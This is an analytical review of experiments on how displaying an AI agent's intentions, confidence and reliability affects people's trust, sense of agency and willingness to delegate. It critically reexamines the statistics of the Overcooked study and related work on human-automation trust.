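The Overcooked experiment could have measured acceptability directly. In *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control and acceptability* (Vantrepotte, Chambon and Berberian, 2023), after each block of a visual task, participants rated how useful and satisfying an assistance system was. Adding these two ratings to the Overcooked questionnaire would have made it unnecessary to use delegation as a proxy. The 2023 study does not validate that proxy, because the computer announced on each trial whether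 the person or the system would choose, so participants could not decide to delegate.

### How strong is the evidence for decoupling?

Le Guillou and colleagues found no significant effect of the display on the score, but the two groups may still have performed differently. The reported *F* of 0.815 corresponds to a difference of about 0.23 standard deviations, and they remark that the graph of the scores looks like a decline for the informed group. If the difference is in that direction, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.7 standard deviations worse to about 0.3 better. The display may therefore have had no effect, raised scores slightly or lowered them considerably.

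This uncertainty comes from the small sample. With 30 people in each group, an experiment has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is about 0.7 standard deviations or more. That is a large effect for a change to what people see on a screen, and an experiment of this size would usually miss a moderate one.

There is reasonable evidence that the score did not rise as much as trust did. If the ratings were roughly normally distributed, the difference in trust was about half a standard deviation, and the interval for the score excludes a gain of that size. However, the size of the trust effect is very uncertain, and the data do not support the stronger claim that the display left performance unchanged.

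The evidence for higher ratings is also weaker than it appears from the reported *p*-values. With 30 people in each group, the *W* values match these *p*-values only if the tests were one-sided, that is, tests for a rise only. Two-sided tests, which are more usual, would give about 0.04 for contribution, 0.06 for trust and 0.11 for fluency, so the central result on trust would narrowly miss significance. A one-sided test is defensible because the researchers had predicted a rise, but they do not mention using one.

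Testing four scales also makes it more likely that at least one result will be significant by chance. The simplest correction divides the 0.05 threshold by four, to 0.0125. Neither contribution nor trust falls below this threshold, even with the reported one-sided p-values. The correction is somewhat too strict here because three of the four scales (trust, contribution and fluency) were positively correlated across participants. Even so, it would be better to replicate the trust result with new participants before relying on it.

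Le Guillou and colleagues also found that people on higher-scoring teams tended to give the agent less credit. They suggest that acting alone was more efficient in this game than coordinating with the agent. But differences in skill could produce the same correlation. Suppose the agent performs 10 useful actions per mission whoever its partner is. A skilled player who performs 20 will get a high score and correctly judge that the agent did a third of the work. A beginner who performs 10 will get a lower score and correctly judge that the agent did half. Score and credit would be negatively correlated even though both players relied on the agent equally. To find out whether relying on the agent lowers the score, researchers would have to vary how much the same player relies on it.

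The agent's weakness limits how far the result applies. Leaving more work to an agent that cooks less well than its partner cannot raise the score much, however good the reasons for trusting it. With a better agent, the score might well have risen along with trust. Le Guillou and colleagues recognise this and propose further experiments with a more efficient agent and with kitchens where the two cooks have to cooperate. They also point out that the task was simple compared with tasks such as search and rescue, where a display of intentions might overload the person.

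The paper's subtitle, "Communication Trumps Performance", goes beyond what the researchers tested. They varied the display but never the agent's ability, so they could not compare how the two affect trust. In the text, they write that they do not mean to deny the role of performance. When Vantrepotte and colleagues varied both the system's reliability and whether it showed its confidence in their visual task, performance mattered more. Ratings of usefulness rose from about 45 for the least reliable system to 67 for the most reliable, but only from 54 to 59 when the system showed its confidence.

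### The follow-up experiments

Berberian, Le Guillou and Pagliari presented the original experiment and two new ones at a workshop in June 2023, in *Communicating AI intentions to boost Human AI cooperation*. They write that the original participants answered the questionnaire after every block, but according to the main paper, they answered it only after the last. This discrepancy affects how to interpret the trust result, because a single final rating may mostly reflect the most recent games, while an average of five ratings would cover the whole session.

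In the second experiment, 68 people played a version of the game in which they could pass items to the agent. The informed group devoted a higher proportion of their actions to passing items (*F* = 9.482, *p* = 0.003) and reported more trust (*F* = 4.085, *p* = 0.047), but scored significantly worse.

Passing an item is much closer to delegation than rating the agent's contribution is. A player who could put an onion in the pot herself but gives it to the agent has deliberately left the next step to the agent. She may still have reasons other than a good opinion of it. For example, if the display shows that the agent's goal is to get an onion, she may take this as a request. Comparing passes with usefulness and satisfaction ratings would help to distinguish these reasons, but Berberian and colleagues report no such comparison. The original experiment used the agent's rated contribution as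 its measure of acceptability. Berberian and colleagues don't report whether that rating rose again, so their paper doesn't show that the result was replicated.

The trust result looks more secure. With equal groups, the new difference would be about half a standard deviation, almost the same as in the original experiment. Combining the two results gives a two-sided *p*-value of roughly 0.006, so chance is unlikely to explain both.

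In the original experiment, Le Guillou and colleagues could not tell whether the display harmed performance or had no effect. The significantly lower score in the second experiment, which used a similar game, makes some harm in the original more likely, although the option of passing items may have created a new way to lose time. In the second experiment, trust rose even though the score fell.

Berberian and colleagues think the agent's poor performance very probably explains why the display did not help, since people who delegate to a weak partner will do worse. They find it remarkable that people cooperated with such an agent once it communicated its intentions. This is a reason for designers to be cautious, because a display may make people more willing to work with an agent even when they would do better alone.

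In the third experiment, 100 participants played some games in which both cooks could reach every ingredient and others in which only the participant could reach certain ones. After each game, they rated how responsible they felt for its success and how much control they felt they had. In the games where they had to take part, the informed participants felt more responsible. Their sense of control also followed events more closely, rising in successful missions and falling when cooperation went badly. Berberian and colleagues report no test statistics for these results, so it is hard to judge how strong they are.

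These findings do not fit well with the idea that the informed players in the original experiment felt they had handed over control. If seeing the agent's intentions made people feel that the agent was in charge, one might expect them to feel less responsible, but they felt more responsible when their part was essential. The two results are compatible if people can give a partner more credit without giving themselves less, but then a higher rating of the agent's contribution does not show that they gave up control.

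Le Guillou continued this research in his doctoral thesis, *Explicabilité de l'agent artificiel* (2023), and found that improving the agent's performance reduced the effect of displaying its intentions, both on what people did and on how they rated the agent. So communication seems to matter most when the agent is weak, and results from a weak agent may not carry over to a highly capable one.

In a further study for the thesis, Le Guillou displayed only the agent's proximal intentions or only its motor intentions. The benefit to trust disappeared, but players still behaved more cooperatively towards the agent, and this time the score did not fall. If cooperative behaviour can increase while people's opinions stay the same, researchers cannot safely infer from it that an agent has become more acceptable. The study also suggests that what is displayed affects performance, perhaps because showing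 every level of intention at once gives people too much to follow or leads them to help the agent when they should be cooking.

### Other experiments with displayed intentions

A larger experiment also found no performance benefit, but ratings did not rise either. *Gap the (Theory of) Mind* (Amitai, Mirsky and Amir, 2025) cites the Overcooked study as a case where trust rose but performance did not. It also cites research by Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues in which people trusted a robot more when it shared its intentions, but performance did not improve significantly.

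In Amitai and colleagues' own game, the participant walks to one of several work stations while an agent tries to guess which one and bring the right tool. The team does better when it needs fewer steps. Some of the 279 participants could always see which stations the agent still considered possible, some could see this by pressing a button, and the rest could not see it. This display showed the agent's beliefs about the person's goal, whereas the Overcooked display showed the agent's own plans.

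The three groups took almost the same number of steps (*p* = 0.965) and almost the same time (*p* = 0.928). With about 93 people per group, the researchers had a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations between any two groups, so these results are better evidence of no large effect than the Overcooked result. But satisfaction ratings did not differ significantly either (*p* = 0.11). The claim in the paper's subtitle that sharing beliefs "boosts collaboration perception" comes from written answers, which ChatGPT sorted into themes and the first author checked. For example, 36 per cent of participants without the display expressed confusion about the agent, while 49 per cent of those who always saw it described trying to influence what the agent did. These answers suggest that people understood the agent better, but they are weak evidence that people liked or trusted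 it more.

Displaying an agent's intentions can also raise the score in Overcooked. In *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (2024), the researchers trained a separate model to predict the AI cook's actions and showed the predictions to its human partner. The AI cooks were trained with two deep reinforcement learning methods, in which a program learns from rewards over many games. In several kitchens, the display helped people understand their partner's intentions and improved the team's performance. This fits Berberian and colleagues' suspicion that their own agent was too weak for the display to help, but the two studies also used different displays and kitchens, which could explain the contrast instead.

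## How an agent's stated intentions and confidence affect its acceptability

Bruno Berberian, one of the Overcooked experiment's researchers, had worked for about a decade on a theory of why people resist automation. The theory is that people lose some of their sense of agency when they let a machine act for them, and that they accept the machine more readily if it shows what it is about to do or how sure it is. Experiments by Berberian and his colleagues give reasonable support to the claim that such displays make a system more acceptable, but much weaker support to the explanation that they do so by restoring the sense of agency.

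### The proposed mechanism

Pagliari and colleagues set out the theory in full. People feel in control of an event when it matches what they predicted. Automation weakens this feeling because the person does less and because the machine may follow rules that the person cannot see, which makes its next move hard to predict. A driver whose assistant suddenly changes lane neither chose the manoeuvre nor expected it. If a screen first announces that the car will overtake the lorry ahead, she still has not chosen the manoeuvre, but she can anticipate it and check that it goes as announced. In theory, she then feels more in control and is more willing to accept the assistant. The proposed sequence is:

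display → better prediction → stronger sense of agency → higher acceptability

The claim that displays affect acceptability through the sense of agency is stronger than the claim that people like explanations. If it is true, a display that makes a system more acceptable should also strengthen the sense of agency.

Automation sometimes makes people feel more in control rather than less. Pagliari and colleagues describe a game by Wen and colleagues in which a computer ignored players' wrong commands. The players had less actual control but felt they had more, apparently because they did better. Vantrepotte and colleagues cite work by Ueda and colleagues suggesting that assistance strengthens the sense of agency at low and medium levels and weakens it only when the machine does more than about 90 per cent of the work. Good results may therefore give people a sense of agency even if they cannot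 predict the machine.

Pagliari and colleagues use Pacherie's three levels of intention to describe what a system should display, as the Overcooked researchers later did. For a car, the distal intention might be to reach the airport by six, the proximal intention to overtake the lorry now, and the motor intention to turn the wheel by a certain angle.

Pagliari and colleagues acknowledge that it is debatable whether machines have intentions. Their proposal requires only that some of a program's internal states serve a similar function and that people readily interpret machines as pursuing goals. They expect the more abstract levels to matter most when a system makes decisions, because people watching the system already attribute its movements to it.

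### Temporal binding

Researchers can measure the sense of agency explicitly, by asking people how much control they felt, or implicitly, through temporal binding. People tend to judge the interval between their own voluntary action and its effect as shorter than an equally long interval between two events they did not cause. One common measure is

binding = estimated interval − actual interval

If a tone follows a key press after 750 milliseconds and the person estimates 600, binding is −150 milliseconds. Researchers take a more negative figure as a sign of a stronger sense of agency. The measure is attractive because people who want to please the experimenter can easily adjust a rating of control, but would hardly know how to adjust a time estimate.

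*Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues, 2012) used both measures in a flight simulator. Thirteen people from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA supervised an aircraft that had to avoid others. In the least automated condition, they chose a new heading, set it and engaged it with a button. The system took over these steps one by one across three further conditions, until participants only watched. After each manoeuvre was engaged, a message reported whether it had succeeded. Participants estimated the delay between the two, and after every nine trials they rated how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre.

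With more automation, participants estimated longer delays and felt less responsible for the manoeuvre. Within each person, the two measures correlated at −0.84 on average. However, each correlation is based on only four points, one per level of automation, and any two measures that change steadily from level to level will correlate highly. In the fully automatic condition, participants had no button press to time, so they judged the delay from a light and a sound instead. The differences among the other three conditions, where everyone pressed the same button, are better evidence that automation weakens the sense of agency.

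### Announcing the next action and showing confidence

Le Goff, Rey and colleagues (2018), in *Agency modulates interactions with automation technologies*, tested whether messages announcing what a system would do next could reverse this loss. They ran two experiments with an aircraft-supervision task. In one display, the word "AVOID" appeared with an arrow, and a mark on a large circle showed the chosen direction. The messages improved participants' acceptance of the system and their performance. According to Pagliari and colleagues, the messages also increased the sense of control, and information about the proximal intention helped beyond information about the motor intention alone.

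Pagliari and colleagues cite this research as showing that a weaker sense of agency directly affects acceptability. But Le Goff and colleagues varied the messages, and these could have improved acceptance and the sense of control independently. For example, a message that made supervision easier might have made people feel more in control and like the system better. To show that the sense of agency itself affects acceptability, researchers would need to change it without changing how helpful the system is.

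Vantrepotte and colleagues then studied a system that displays its confidence. In *Leveraging human agency to improve confidence and acceptability in human-machine interactions* (2022), participants had to avoid an obstacle. On some trials they chose the direction, and on others the system chose for them. The system either displayed its confidence in each direction, from 0 to 100, or displayed nothing. Such ratings show how close the system came to choosing the other direction, with 55 for left and 45 for right, for example, indicating a close choice.

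When the system showed its confidence, participants had a stronger sense of agency, were surer of the decision, performed better and rated the system more favourably. These results fit the theory. But participants also had a stronger sense of agency when the system made the choice, whereas the theory starts from a loss of agency. The researchers attribute the increase to the lighter mental load. The sense of agency was also stronger on harder trials, where one might expect people to feel less in control.

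### Reliability compared with displayed confidence

In their 2023 experiment, Vantrepotte and colleagues also varied the system's reliability. They recruited 40 people and excluded six whose time estimates barely tracked the real delays, leaving 34 for analysis. On each of 432 trials, a cloud of moving dots appeared for 0.8 seconds, and the participant pressed an arrow key to avoid it. On average, one of the three systems performed worse than the participants, one about as well, and one better. When a system showed its confidence, the figure reflected its actual reliability and the difficulty of the trial.

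The table compares how reliability and the confidence display affected mean ratings out of 100, with partial eta squared in brackets. This effect size is the variation a factor explains divided by the sum of that variation and the unexplained variation.

| Rating | Least to most reliable system | Confidence hidden to shown |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 45 to 67 (0.64) | 54 to 59 (0.22) |
| Satisfaction | 39 to 74 (0.84) | 55 to 60 (0.17) |

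Reliability affected usefulness more than four times as much as the confidence display did, and satisfaction about eight times as much. These ratios depend on which systems the researchers compared, and would have been smaller if the worst system had been better. Even so, going from the middle system to the best raised usefulness by 12 points, more than twice the effect of the display.

Participants may have rated the system that displayed its confidence as more useful partly because it helped them with the task. On trials where they chose for themselves, only that system gave them any guidance, and they were right 82 per cent of the time with it and 79 per cent without it. This help cannot explain the display's whole benefit, because the display significantly increased satisfaction only for the least reliable system, where it did not significantly improve accuracy. Perhaps people who must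 follow a poor system's choice mind less if it shows that its confidence is low.

The sense of agency was strongest with the system people found least acceptable. Average binding was −159 milliseconds with the least reliable system and −127 with the most reliable. Vantrepotte and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that people put more mental effort into a task when they cannot rely on the machine. In the same paper, they write that they expected lower reliability to reduce both the sense of agency and acceptability, which contradicts the first prediction. The theory of acceptance depends on the second prediction, but the binding results showed the opposite.

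The confidence display had no significant overall effect on binding either, although the abstract mentions a stronger sense of agency with the more explicable system. Judging from the published means, showing confidence changed binding from about −134 to −184 milliseconds with the least reliable system, but from about −134 to −121 with the most reliable. The display thus strengthened the sense of agency and increased satisfaction with the least reliable system, as the theory predicts, but people were very satisfied with the most reliable system even though binding was weak. Similarly, a driver who closely watches an erratic assistant may feel responsible for every manoeuvre and still want a better assistant.

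Without the confidence display, binding was unexpectedly stronger when the system chose (−156 milliseconds) than when the participant did (−121). With the display, the difference was not significant. If binding measures the sense of agency, then without the display people felt more agency over a choice the system imposed than over their own, which casts doubt on the measure.

### When the two measures of agency disagree

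Defenders of the theory could reply that binding does not capture the feeling of control that matters for acceptance. Vantrepotte and colleagues suggest something similar, that binding reflects the effort people think they should invest, while acceptability depends on the control they feel. But they deliberately did not ask participants to rate how much control they felt, because participants who had just reported feeling in control might then rate the system as more acceptable. Without such ratings, the experiment cannot show whether felt control rose with acceptability.

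*Working with an Online Artificial Partner Enhances Implicit and Reduces Explicit Sense of Agency* (Le, Burke and Bayliss, 2026) found that implicit and explicit measures of people's sense of control can move in opposite directions. Participants watched a growing circle and pressed a key to stop it before it turned red. The later they stopped it, the fewer points they lost, but they lost the most if it turned red. They played alone or with "Bobby", a program with a smiling avatar that could also stop the circle. After each trial, they held down a key to reproduce the delay between a tone and the circle's change of colour (the implicit measure), and rated their control from 1 to 100 (the explicit measure).

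In the first experiment, with 123 people analysed, rated control fell from 69 when people played alone to 63 when they played with Bobby. The reproduced interval fell from 0.98 to 0.91 of the real one, which means stronger binding. In the second experiment, with 102 people, rated control fell from 72 to 62 and the reproduced interval from 0.89 to 0.84. When Bobby only watched, neither measure differed significantly from playing alone.

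The fall in rated control is well established, but the increase in binding is not. Le and colleagues report Bayes factors, which express how much better the data fit a difference than no difference. Across both experiments, the factor was over 1,000 for rated control but only about 3 for binding. Their explanation is that pressing the key became more of a choice when participants could have left the job to Bobby. People may therefore have felt more strongly that they caused the effect while feeling less in charge of the situation.

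This explanation matters for delegation because a person who takes control back from an agent makes a choice that someone working alone does not have. Binding might therefore increase at that moment even if the person thinks poorly of the agent.

Kong (2026), in *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency*, adds that binding may also arise from causality, predictability or attention. Explicit and implicit measures often do not correlate, according to the same paper, so their agreement in the 2012 flight simulator study may be unusual. Ratings of control seem better for studying acceptability, because the theory relies on people's desire to feel in charge, and people can report that feeling.

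Experiments on simulated driving give the theory some support on both measures. Le Bars, Houdoyer and colleagues (2023), in *Sense of Agency in Human – AI Interaction*, found the strongest implicit agency when the driving system explained both its proximal and its distal intentions. In *Aligning Minds and Machines*, automation reduced people's rated control, and explanations partly restored it, especially when they covered both kinds of intention. The benefit was smaller when participants had stated what they wanted and the outcome did not match it. These findings concern the effect of explanations on agency and do not establish whether greater agency makes a system more acceptable.

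Detailed explanations can also make people feel less autonomous. In *The Transparency Paradox*, 557 business students made organisational decisions with recommendations from an AI system. Those who received detailed reasons rated their autonomy at 3.73 on average, compared with 3.84 for those who received little explanation. The difference is small (0.19 standard deviations), and autonomy, the sense of owning a decision, is not quite the same as the sense of agency. The direction is still plausible, because a long argument for hiring a candidate may leave the manager feeling that someone else made the decision, whereas a message announcing an aircraft's next turn helps the operator predict it.

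### Acceptance of wrong outputs

Explanations that make people more willing to accept a system's output may also make them accept its mistakes. In 2021, Bansal and colleagues found that explanations increased people's agreement with AI recommendations whether or not the recommendations were correct. *The Transparency Paradox* adds that people's decisions did not improve. That research predates today's language models, which can produce a fluent justification for almost any answer.

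In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) ran a similar test with a language model. They gave high-school graduates science and mathematics problems that most of them could not solve, taken from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The model's answer appeared alone or with one of four additions: its reasoning trace (the text it generated before answering), a summary of that trace, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it. Each condition had 25 participants, who each judged whether eight answers were correct. Four of the eight were wrong, and participants earned 25 cents per correct judgement.

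Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them. They report how many right answers people accepted and how many judgements were correct. Because half the answers were wrong, the remaining figure follows:

wrong answers accepted = 1 + right answers accepted − 2 × correct judgements

| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
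|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Full reasoning trace | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

The one-sided argument raised acceptance of right answers by 14 points and of wrong answers by 5. Each percentage is based on about 100 judgements, so a 5-point difference could easily be due to chance. The evidence that explanations lead people to accept more errors is therefore weak, while the evidence that they help people recognise correct answers is somewhat better. People accepted wrong answers least often when shown arguments for and against, but that 6-point fall is about as uncertain, and their overall accuracy was no higher than with the reasoning trace.

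People notice some kinds of mistake in an AI system's reasoning more often than others. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed 800 people an AI system's moral judgement of a situation, with reasoning that was either sound or contained a planted flaw. Participants noticed 69 per cent of contradictions and 66 per cent of invented details, but only 39 per cent of missing steps. Their trust in the system fell from 3.2 on a seven-point scale for sound reasoning to 2.3 when the reasoning contained a contradiction, but only to 2.9 when it had missing steps.

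Park and colleagues assigned the agent's tone at random, so it carried no information about whether the reasoning was sound. Compared with a neutral tone, a confident tone lowered participants' odds of reporting an error by about 40 per cent but had almost no effect on their agreement or trust. In the 2023 dot experiment, by contrast, the displayed confidence reflected the system's real chance of being right, and participants' agreement with its choices on hard trials depended more on whether the system was good or bad. Designers should therefore not expect confident wording to have the same effect as an accurate confidence score.

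Palod and colleagues cite work by Zhang and colleagues in which confidence scores brought people's trust closer to the system's accuracy but did not improve their decisions, because people could not tell which outputs were right among those with the same score.

A displayed plan can mislead people too. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), 248 people used a language-model agent that wrote out a plan before carrying it out step by step. The agent worked well when its plan was good and users stepped in where necessary, but users easily misjudged plans that only looked plausible. An intention-based explanation can likewise accurately describe what an agent will do even when the action is a mistake.

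*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes earlier work in which explanations protected people from wrong advice only if the explanations made checking easier or more worthwhile than trusting the system. Links to sources also helped people separate good suggestions from bad ones. By this standard, a message announcing a left turn is much more useful to a driver who can see the road than to a passenger who cannot.

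Better information can also reduce delegation while increasing acceptability. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them* (2025) cites several studies in which people relied less on language models that expressed uncertainty. Yet Vantrepotte and colleagues' participants preferred systems that showed their uncertainty. If a driving assistant warns that it is unsure of the lane markings in fog, the driver may find it more acceptable because of the warning but still take the wheel herself.

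## Why people hand over control or keep it

The classic explanation is that people use an automatic system when they trust it more than they trust themselves. More than thirty years of experiments largely support this, so a delegation rate reflects how people compare the agent with themselves as well as what they think of the agent. People also delegate or refuse for reasons that do not depend on who would do the task better. They may want to decide for themselves, avoid blame, cheat without saying so, or hide that they used AI.

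### Trust compared with self-confidence

John Lee and Neville Moray developed the classic model in the early 1990s. In simplified form, a person hands over control when

*T* − *S* + *b* > 0

where *T* is trust in the automation, *S* is confidence in doing the job by hand, and *b* is the person's standing preference for automatic or manual control. Suppose an operator rates her trust in a controller at 7 out of 10 and her self-confidence at 6, and has no standing preference. She leaves the controller on automatic. If practice then raises her self-confidence to 8, she switches to manual control, although she thinks as well of the controller as before.

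*Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) describes four experiments with a simulated pasteurisation plant, where operators divided the work between themselves and three automatic controllers. In the first, a fault in the plant continued to affect trust for several trials. In the second, a statistical model combining trust, self-confidence and each operator's standing preference explained 60.9 to 86.5 per cent of the variation in use of the controllers. The third replicated this result with different faults.

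These percentages probably overstate how much trust and self-confidence explain. Lee's time-series model also predicts later values from earlier ones, and an operator who has just been using automatic control is likely to still be using it. The percentages also include the standing preferences, which matched operators' general attitudes to automation. Someone who likes automation will use both good and mediocre controllers more than a sceptic would, so part of any delegation rate does not depend on the particular agent.

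*Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention* (Muir and Moray, 1996) reports two more experiments with a simulated pasteurisation plant. Operators used the automation when they trusted it and did the work by hand when they didn't, with a high correlation between trust and use. Trust depended mainly on how competent the automation seemed. Any sign of incompetence lowered it, even one that had no effect on the plant's overall performance. Here trust fell while performance held steady, a mismatch in the opposite direction from the Overcooked result.

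Operators in these experiments also monitored the automation less when they trusted it more. In Lee's fourth experiment, operators likewise checked untrusted automation more often. A delegation rate does not measure how often operators check the automation.

Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting human-machine trust*, tried to replicate Muir and Moray's account of how trust develops, in which it rests first on faith, then on dependability and finally on predictability. They found that faith was not the best predictor of overall trust. FORRT, an organisation that keeps a public record of replications, lists Muir and Moray's 1996 paper with one replication and the outcome "failed". That outcome concerns the order in which the parts of trust develop, not the link between trust and use.

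### Beliefs about an AI's accuracy

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* measures the same comparison with a simulated AI assistant. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju recruited 240 adults in the United States to check sentences for grammar, plan day trips and answer questions about pictures, with ten trials of each. On each trial, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, and could earn a bonus of up to £3 for good performance. The researchers scripted the AI's answers so that 30 per cent were right for grammar, 60 per cent for trips and 90 per cent for pictures. After each trial, participants saw the correct answer, then rated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to be right next time and how confident they were in their own ability.

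The researchers fitted a logistic model, which predicts the chance of a yes-or-no choice:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + 1.92*B* − 1.54*S*

Here *p* is the chance of delegating, *B* is the person's belief in the AI's accuracy and *S* is their self-confidence. Both ratings come from the preceding trial and are divided by 100 to run from 0 to 1. The term *a* covers everything else, including the task and the trial number. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds, which are the chance of delegating divided by the chance of not delegating. Each coefficient is the change in this logarithm when a rating goes from 0 to 100, so a 10-point rise in belief multiplies the odds by *e*^0.192, or about 1.21, and a 10-point rise in self-confidence multiplies them by *e*^−0.154, or about 0.86.

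The paper gives no value for *a*, so converting odds into delegation rates requires an assumed starting point. In the table, that starting point is a person who rates both the AI and themselves at 60 and delegates half the time.

| Belief in the AI's accuracy | Self-confidence | Predicted delegation rate |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 | 50% (assumed) |
| 80 | 60 | 59% |
| 60 | 80 | 42% |
| 80 | 80 | 52% |

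Between the first row and the last, the person's opinion of the AI improves by 20 points, but the delegation rate rises by only 2 percentage points because self-confidence also rises. If self-confidence had risen by 25 points, the delegation rate would not have changed. A company that trained its staff well while improving its AI assistant could therefore see no change in delegation and wrongly conclude that the staff thought no better of the assistant.

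If people simply compared the AI with themselves, the two coefficients would be the same size. They differ by 0.38 (1.92 versus 1.54), only slightly more than the standard error of either (0.32 and 0.34), so the results are compatible with a simple comparison. Maehigashi and colleagues also found nearly equal and opposite weights in the curve they fitted to data from their line-tracing game, though those weights were for the actual abilities of partner and player.

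The evidence about self-confidence is less consistent than the evidence about belief. The coefficient for self-confidence was −1.12 when the statistical model excluded belief. On the first trial of each task it was −0.23 and not significant, but this estimate is too imprecise to contradict the others (standard error 0.62). Adding belief to the model probably strengthened the effect of self-confidence because people who find a question easy also expect the AI to get it right, and these two judgements have opposite effects on delegation. The paper's introduction states that self-confidence did not predict delegation once the model included belief, but the results show that it did.

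The task type also made a large difference. In a statistical model that included belief but not self-confidence, the odds of delegating were about 3.2 times as high for picture questions as for grammar at the same level of belief. Belief would have to rise by about 65 points to have as large an effect. People may have felt less able to answer the picture questions, or less inclined to make the effort. Either way, when two agents do different work, their delegation rates are very weak evidence of which one people find more acceptable.

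Delegation also lags behind an agent's real performance, because people revise their beliefs slowly. Suppose someone expects the AI to be right 60 per cent of the time and gives this expectation as much weight as four observed answers. After one correct answer, Bayes' rule (the standard formula for revising a probability) raises the expectation to

(4 × 0.6 + 1) / 5 = 0.68

Participants moved in the right direction but only about half as far, which here would mean 64 per cent instead of 68. The delegation rate in the first few trials will therefore tend to understate how willing people will eventually be to use an agent that turns out better than they expected, and overstate it for one that turns out worse.

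Biswas and colleagues also conclude that people carry their beliefs about the AI from one task to the next. A belief 10 points higher at the end of one task predicted a belief about 3 points higher at the start of the next. Much of this link may exist because some people expect more of AI than others do, whatever the task. When the researchers compared participants only with themselves, the figure fell to 0.4 points and was no longer significant, although a comparison with two observations per person can understate such an effect. Task order is a better test because it was randomised. People started a task expecting about 5 points more of the AI if it had been right 90 per cent of the time on the previous task than if it had been right 30 per cent of the time. According to the logistic model, that difference would raise a delegation rate of 50 per cent by 2 or 3 percentage points.

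### Performance compared with reputation

People may also hear about an agent before they use it. In *Performance rather than Reputation Affects Humans’ Trust towards an Artificial Agent* (2025), Becker and colleagues had 253 people play a cooperative version of Tetris with an agent that was either good or bad at the game. Before playing, participants read a description that gave the agent a good or bad reputation, regardless of its actual skill.

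Reputation affected how much people said they trusted the agent before they played, but the agent's performance overrode that effect as soon as play began. Performance influenced delegation during the game and trust ratings afterwards. Trust changed most when the agent's performance conflicted with its reputation.

How delegation was counted helps to explain why reputation mattered so little. In *An agent's reputation and skill affect self-reported trust differently from behavioral trust*, Becker and colleagues describe a game in which players chose one of four pieces and placed it without time pressure. A trial counted as delegation if the player let the agent choose the piece. Players could therefore try the agent easily and see at once whether it had chosen sensibly. They suggest that reputation has less influence when people can explore a new tool in this way. In such a game, a player's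 first few delegations may be experiments that reflect curiosity more than how acceptable the agent is.

Becker also found that the effect of the agent's skill on trust after the game depended on the participant's own performance. In the classic model, trust and self-confidence are separate quantities that people weigh against each other. If people judge an agent partly by their own performance, a trust questionnaire does not fully separate trust from self-confidence either.

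These results are hard to reconcile with the claim in the Overcooked paper's subtitle that communication "trumps" performance. However, a reputation and a display of intentions are different kinds of communication. A few rounds of play can confirm or refute a reputation, whereas a display gives people new information at every step and helps them predict the agent. Becker and colleagues' experiment shows that observed performance can outweigh what people heard beforehand, but not whether a display would have changed delegation. In experiments by Vantrepotte and colleagues, the system's reliability affected ratings much more than its confidence display did, and in Le Guillou's thesis, displayed intentions mattered less when the agent was better. Together, these findings suggest that performance matters more when people can easily see it. To settle the question for delegation, researchers would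 have to vary an agent's skill and its display in the same game and let players choose whether to hand over control.

### The wish to decide for oneself

Trust in AI is strategically motivated, according to one of the six principles in the review by Everett and colleagues. Delegation probably is too, so people may have motives besides getting the task done well. For example, they may keep control because they value making the decision themselves.

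In *Beyond Algorithm Aversion*, Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025) tested how much profit people will give up to keep the final decision. In their first experiment, 211 people imagined investing a tenth of their monthly income and chose between an algorithm and a human expert. Each option offered a profit of either 3 or 21 per cent, and either left the final decision to the participant or made the investment automatically. Participants rated their preference from 1 (definitely the expert) to 7 (definitely the algorithm).

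Promised profit affected participants' answers far more than control did. Raising the algorithm's promised profit raised the average answer from 2.57 to 4.97, while giving participants the final say over the algorithm raised it only from 3.49 to 3.99. In the second experiment, 210 people had £1 of real money to invest, and control had no significant effect.

The third experiment, with another 210 people, asked them to imagine that an algorithm or a human expert was choosing them a romantic date. Here control mattered more than accuracy. Giving participants the final say over the algorithm's choice moved the average from 2.66 to 4.36, while raising its accuracy from 75 to 95 per cent moved it from 2.89 to 4.19. (These three samples add up to 631 people, although the paper's abstract gives a total of 841.)

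The relative importance of control and benefit depends on the amounts the researchers chose. A sevenfold difference in profit is bound to look important, and a smaller one would have made control look more important. But the effect of control was more than three times as large for dating as for investment, which the choice of profits cannot easily explain. People evidently care more about deciding for themselves in some parts of life than in others.

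Participants in the experiment with real money could gain at most 21 pence and could lose only money that the researchers had given them. These stakes are much lower than those of trusting an agent with one's savings, so the experiment does not show that people stop caring about control when the consequences are real.

People want to make decisions themselves, so how much they delegate understates how acceptable they find an agent. Someone who picks the algorithm because it leaves her the final say finds it acceptable to work with, but she has delegated only the advice. Schaap and colleagues did not let participants decide without help, so their results show which adviser or decision-maker people prefer, but not how many would refuse both.

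A researcher could measure this wish by raising an agent's known accuracy until the person is willing to hand over:

price of handing over = lowest agent accuracy at which the person delegates − the person's own accuracy as they see it

Suppose a woman believes that she gets 70 per cent of decisions right, and delegates to one agent only if it gets at least 85 per cent right. The 15-point gap may combine a wish to decide for herself with a dislike of this particular agent, but comparing two agents on the same task can separate them. If she requires 95 per cent accuracy from a second agent, the extra 10 points must come from something about that agent, because her self-confidence and her wish to decide have not changed. This difference between agents would be a much better measure of acceptability than the delegation rate.

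### Avoiding blame

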